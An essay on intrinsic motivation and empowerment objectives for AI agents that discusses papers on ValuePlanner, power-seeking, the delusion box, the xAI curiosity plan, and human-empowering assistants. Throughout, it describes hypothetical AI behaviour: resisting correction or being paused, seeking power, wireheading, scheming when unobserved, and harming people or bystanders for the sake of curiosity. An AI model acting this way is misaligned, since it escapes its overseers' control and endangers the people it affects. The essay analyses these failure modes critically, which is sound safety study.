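Some agents are hard to classify as driven by either intrinsic motivation or task rewards. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent in a simulated home that decides for itself whether to tidy up, rest or play a game. A language model proposes goals and criticises its own proposals, and a conventional planning program turns the goals into actions. According to the paper, the agent has no explicit external goal or reward function, only an "intrinsic value system".

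They built that system from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, and they edited the list to suit a household. They dropped power, tradition and universalism, and split security into bodily security and security of the surroundings. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship". They also left out self-direction, as something implicit in any autonomous agent, and introduced "enrichment", which an agent gets from doing everyday activities with care. This left seven values. The agent's score for a sequence of actions is

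$$\Delta V = \sum_t w \cdot \Delta V_t$$

where $\Delta V_t$ lists how much step $t$ contributes to each value, and $w$ is a fixed list of weights that the researchers call a persona.

Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 to stewardship and 1 to hedonism, while playing a game adds 4 to hedonism alone. A persona with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism gets 4.2 from cleaning and 0.8 from the game. If the weights are swapped, it gets 1.8 from cleaning and 3.2 from the game. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the dish-washing robot's reward, and the researchers choose the weights here too.

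Zhang and colleagues say that their score differs from an ordinary reward because a program computes it afterwards from the whole sequence of actions. They require repeated actions of the same kind to count for less, to stop an agent from cleaning a clean table again and again. This is a sensible precaution against specification gaming, and designers of task rewards take similar ones.

The values have one property of an intrinsic objective: none of them names a particular task, and the same persona could act in many different homes. They are "intrinsic" here in the sense that the agent carries them from one situation to the next, but someone outside the agent chose them, and they don't arise from its experience. Part of the specification also comes from a language model, which scores how much each action contributes to stewardship or enrichment. By these scores, ValuePlanner averaged 17.1,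 compared with 7.6 to 11.9 for four other designs. In a study with 13 people, human comparisons of the agents' behaviour correlated strongly with the scores, so the scores seem to reflect roughly what people mean by those words.

### What "optional" can mean

Hafner and colleagues claim that expressive world models make task rewards "optional". This is easiest to defend as a claim about learning, since agents such as Plan2Explore learn a great deal before anyone gives them a task. The reward factor in APD is also literally optional, because the target is complete without it.

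Intrinsic motivation alone isn't enough to make an agent do what its owner wants. Suppose two people buy the same robot for identical houses, and one wants the lamp on at night while the other wants it off. If the robot's objective depends only on its own experience, and neither owner gives it any sign of what they want, it will behave the same way in both houses. At least one owner will be disappointed, however good the robot's world model is. Identifying one wish among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information, and exploration can't provide that information if the robot would observe the same things whatever its owner wanted.

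A curious robot might get those bits by watching its owner turn the lamp off every evening. But knowing what she wants doesn't give the robot a reason to do it. A robot that maximises information gain would learn her habit and move on to something less familiar. The designer still has to connect her wishes to the robot's objective.

That connection doesn't have to be a numerical reward that the owner writes. She could give an instruction, demonstrate the task or show a picture of the result. Task rewards may therefore become optional in practice, but the designer still has to specify the task. The exception is a designer with no particular task in mind, such as a scientist simulating how animals explore. The intrinsic objective is her whole specification, and she has to choose its sensors as carefully as another designer would choose a penalty for broken glass.

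## Whether curiosity or influence is a safe final goal

A designer who can't list everything she cares about might give an agent a general objective instead, such as learning or having influence, but this may not be safe. One reason for doubt is that knowledge and influence help with almost any goal. A robot that has to fetch milk and one that has to water the plants can both use a map of the house, a charged battery and a key to the kitchen. Agents with very different final goals therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, a tendency that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called **instrumental convergence**.

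Suppose an agent reaches a junction. The left path leads to one room, where the agent has to stay. The right path leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. If someone assigns rewards to the four rooms at random, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is best three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The results hold for most possible rewards, but a designer can still choose an exception. For example, if she rewards only the room on the left, the agent turns left.

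### When a means becomes an end

An agent that wants influence only as a means can have enough of it. Suppose the milk robot succeeds 95% of the time and success is worth 1. A key to the neighbour's flat would raise its chances to 96%, but getting the key would take time and energy worth 0.05, so the robot doesn't try to get it.

A robot that maximises empowerment, its influence over what it later senses, has no task by which to judge the key unnecessary. Its score rises by 0.69 nats each time it doubles the number of outcomes it can reliably bring about, however large that number already is. Unless each doubling is harder to achieve than the last, the robot has no reason to stop.

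Curiosity about a fixed unknown eventually runs out, but if the unknown is the whole universe, it runs out too late to protect anyone.

A task reward doesn't guarantee restraint either. If taking the key had no downside, the milk robot would take it for even a tiny improvement in its chances of success. But more power can be useless for a task, whereas an agent that values power for itself always benefits from more.

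In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) contrast this second source of power seeking with the usual instrumental account. They imagine two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent many more possible actions. An agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent between them, but an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region that gives it more control.

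Their mathematical claim is stronger. It concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. Simplified, their central equation is

$$\text{variational empowerment} = I - \mathrm{KL}[\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta]$$

where $I$ is the agent's actual empowerment, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\zeta$ is the agent's current mixture of policies. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero and the left-hand side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment.

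This doesn't follow, because the left-hand side can't rise above $I$, and learning the best policy needn't change $I$. Suppose the highest reward is in a cell with a single button. An agent that has learned to go there and stay has zero divergence but also zero empowerment.

The example of the two regions doesn't depend on this equation and holds for any agent whose objective really is empowerment. The argument needs another step for an agent that is only curious. Such an agent can want to learn about a distant star without wanting to control it, but a larger telescope, more electricity and protection from anyone who might switch it off would still help it learn. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that their concerns apply even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

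### The delusion box

The best theoretical argument for curiosity is that it gives an agent a reason to keep observing the world as it is. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes this argument with a thought experiment about ideal learners. Each learner considers every program that could be producing its observations and discards those that the observations contradict.

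They then add a **delusion box**, a device between the world and the agent's senses. Every action now has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a short program for the box. The program can change an observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

A reward maximiser receives its reward as part of each observation, as a number from 0 to 1. It can program the box to replace that number with 1 every time. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability $q$, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it. Using the box is then worth at least $q$ per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $q\bar r + (1-q)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

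$$q > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, that happens when the agent is about 67% sure that the box exists. The agent has understood its objective, which was to maximise the number it receives. It can still see the rest of the world accurately, because it only needs to falsify the reward.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, to feed itself the observations that count as reaching the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly uses it too, because it can then give itself a simple sequence and never make another mistake, much as it could by staying in a dark room.

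The knowledge seeker's goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some later date. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, which differ only in whether each of three closed boxes holds a black or a white card. The agent could program the delusion box to show it three black cards, but it would then see the same thing in all eight worlds and rule out none. If it opens the real boxes, it rules out seven worlds and gains $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal knowledge seeker would not consistently use the delusion box, and suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

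Their knowledge seeker could resist the false inputs of a delusion box and still watch random noise indefinitely. It assumes that every possible world is a deterministic program, so it treats each colour on a random screen as new information about which program is running.

Designers can also prevent self-deception without making an agent curious. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its inputs. A robot that wants milk in the fridge can then predict that a false picture of milk won't put any there. This requires an accurate model, but an inaccurate one causes simpler problems whatever the agent's goal is, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

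In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its code could interrupt its perfect reward. The knowledge seeker doesn't become a pure survivor, because it learns nothing by merely staying intact. But it still has to prevent changes to its code to keep learning, which gives it a reason to resist people who want to correct it. Ring and Orseau rightly say that this agent behaves as designed, but the design includes no concern for people.

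### A curious AI that finds people interesting

Elon Musk proposed in 2023 that curiosity could supply that concern. When he introduced his company xAI, he said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

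The blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with the last point, but argued in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result.

Musk's comparison between Earth and Mars leaves out most of the options. A very powerful AI could also rearrange the Earth, so it would compare what it could learn from humanity as it is with what it could learn by using the same matter and energy differently. Alexander suggests it might dissect a few thousand people to find the basic principles and then run simulations. It might also make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group.

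A curious AI can also lose interest in people. Suppose studying a contented town yields 50 bits of information in the first year, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and 6.25 in the fourth. If the AI could use the same land for an experiment that yields 10 bits a year, it would replace the town after three years.

A supporter of Musk's plan could reply that people never become fully predictable, because they keep producing new music, science and jokes. This would give the AI a reason to keep something inventive around, but not necessarily humans. Alexander asks whether an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. Even if the AI did keep people around, they wouldn't have to be happy or free. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds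 It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about an AI that values truth above all else, because happy, healthy, free humans aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

The post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes between valuing truth because it helps one make useful predictions and valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. A doctor who studies a disease to cure it has a reason not to harm her patients in the process, but an AI that valued only the knowledge would have no such reason.

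Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Training can reward actions that look curious, but many different objectives would produce those actions. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. Another might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate its picture of the world. A third might measure interest by complexity and prefer random noise to people. Agents that maximise input entropy already do something close to this.

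These scenarios are speculative, and Alexander calls the discussion "a bit overdramatic", but his point about mistakes doesn't depend on their details. If an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. An AI that is curious above all else wouldn't stop just because its owner told it to.

### Giving people influence instead

An AI could try to increase people's influence instead of its own. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed this in 2017 as a replacement for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. A robot needs to understand the word "harm" to follow such a law. A robot that tracks people's empowerment might recognise many harms without that understanding, since someone who is injured or locked in a room can bring about fewer outcomes.

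Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned the idea into a training objective:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a_t^H$ is the human's action, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The robot is rewarded when the human's actions make a large difference to what happens later, so it doesn't have to work out what the human wants.

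A program estimates this influence by comparing how likely a later state is given the person's action with how likely it is when the action is unknown. Suppose the water is hot 80% of the time a minute after she presses a button, but only 20% of the time overall. When she presses the button and gets hot water, the robot's reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39 nats.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare dishes together. The "human" was a program trained to imitate a player, and the scores are the rewards the pair earned in three kitchens:

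| Kitchen | Empowering the player | Inferring the player's reward | AvE, an earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the competition was weak because the assistant that tried to infer the player's reward did not clearly outperform a random one in any of them. In one kitchen, the empowering assistant followed the player's lead. It waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

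### Having options and getting what one wants

Myers and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, which is that an assistant designed to preserve people's options could steer them away from choices that reduce those options. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. People often give up options deliberately when they marry, make promises or spend ten years learning the violin.

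Under certain assumptions, high empowerment provably guarantees a minimum level of reward for the person. The guarantee is an average over goals spread evenly across everything she could want, so we can infer little from it about someone with one particular wish. She might prefer one good restaurant to four bad ones, even though her empowerment is 1.39 nats with the four and zero with the one.

The formula also uses the person's realised empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves. Suppose Ana wants the lamp on every evening and always presses the switch. Her action is completely predictable, so her realised empowerment is zero. If the robot could make her so undecided that she pressed the switch half the time, it would rise to 0.69 nats. Measuring potential empowerment instead would remove the incentive to make her undecided, but it would fully count options she never wants to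 use.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice without estimating all the person's options. Their programming assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the user. To create training examples, they take code that people have written and use a language model to find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.77 and all four only 0.23, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

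In a small study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The 78% is consistent with 14 of the 18 people choosing this assistant, which gives the reported p-value of 0.015 in a one-sided test but about 0.03 in a two-sided test.

The users could easily judge this kind of help because they had a program to write and could reject any suggestion. The training method also measures how predictable the next words are, so the study is better evidence for stopping when the user has a decision to make than for maximising people's influence in general.

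### When several people share a room

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach targets, and the assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each type of assistant:

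| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's target for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander to keep it out of the way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, since its calculation assumed that the bystander would move randomly.

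These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost. If they count even slight losses, an assistant with no systematic effect would cause a loss in about half the layouts, so the rates of 27% and 31% are not clear evidence that empowering the user usually harms bystanders. The difference between 27% and 96% is much clearer, and in that comparison the empowerment objective was safer.

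Yang and colleagues also tested an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and someone had to decide that the two people should count equally.

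Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a principled way to make that decision. They object that the usual measure of empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals, so they start with a list of possible goals for each person. $C_g$ is the person's chance of reaching goal $g$, discounted for delay. Her power, in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

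where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With their suggested value of 2, someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she chooses has none.

The power of a group is then

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ controls the aversion to inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while one person with 4 bits and another with none give −0.09. An AI that maximises this total therefore has a strong reason to help the person with less power.

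The formula assumes a fixed group of people. If someone applied it unchanged to a growing population, each new person would lower the total. A third person with 2 bits, for example, would reduce it from 1 to 0.42, although nobody else had lost anything. The assistant would then have a new reason to discourage people from having children.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would lead an AI to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They derive the objective from explicit principles and leave tests at scale to a companion paper. But the objective could also lead an AI to take power from some people to give it to others, since moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. The AI might also have a reason to refuse to be paused if people would lose power while it was off.

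### Rewards that depend on thoughts

People are curious and enjoy having influence, yet most don't treat their neighbours like lab animals. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes connects this to the kind of reward the human brain uses. In 2025 he argued that almost all reward functions in AI research are "behaviourist", meaning that they depend only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Human social drives also depend on what a person is thinking. Someone can feel guilty about a theft nobody will discover, or proud when she imagines a friend's approval.

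Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually lead sufficiently capable, brain-like AI to scheme, because a penalty for bad behaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose stealing is worth 2 to an agent, the penalty is 10, and its supervisors notice one theft in ten. If the penalty depends on what they observe, stealing is worth 2 − 1 = 1 on average, and the agent learns to steal when it is unlikely to get caught. If the penalty applies whenever the agent knowingly plans a theft, stealing is worth 2 − 10 = −8 whether or not anyone is watching.

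The argument assumes that supervision is imperfect, since the two penalties would be equivalent if supervisors noticed every theft. This is reasonable for an AI that knows more than the people checking it. It is less clear how a designer would build the alternative. She would need to recognise a plan to steal inside the agent, and training might teach the agent to plan thefts in a form that her detector misses.

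A reward isn't safe just because it depends on the agent's thoughts. Information gain depends on what an agent believes, but it gives the agent no reason to care about anyone. In Byrnes's account, more specific drives restrain people by making them care about others' feelings and opinions even when they are alone.
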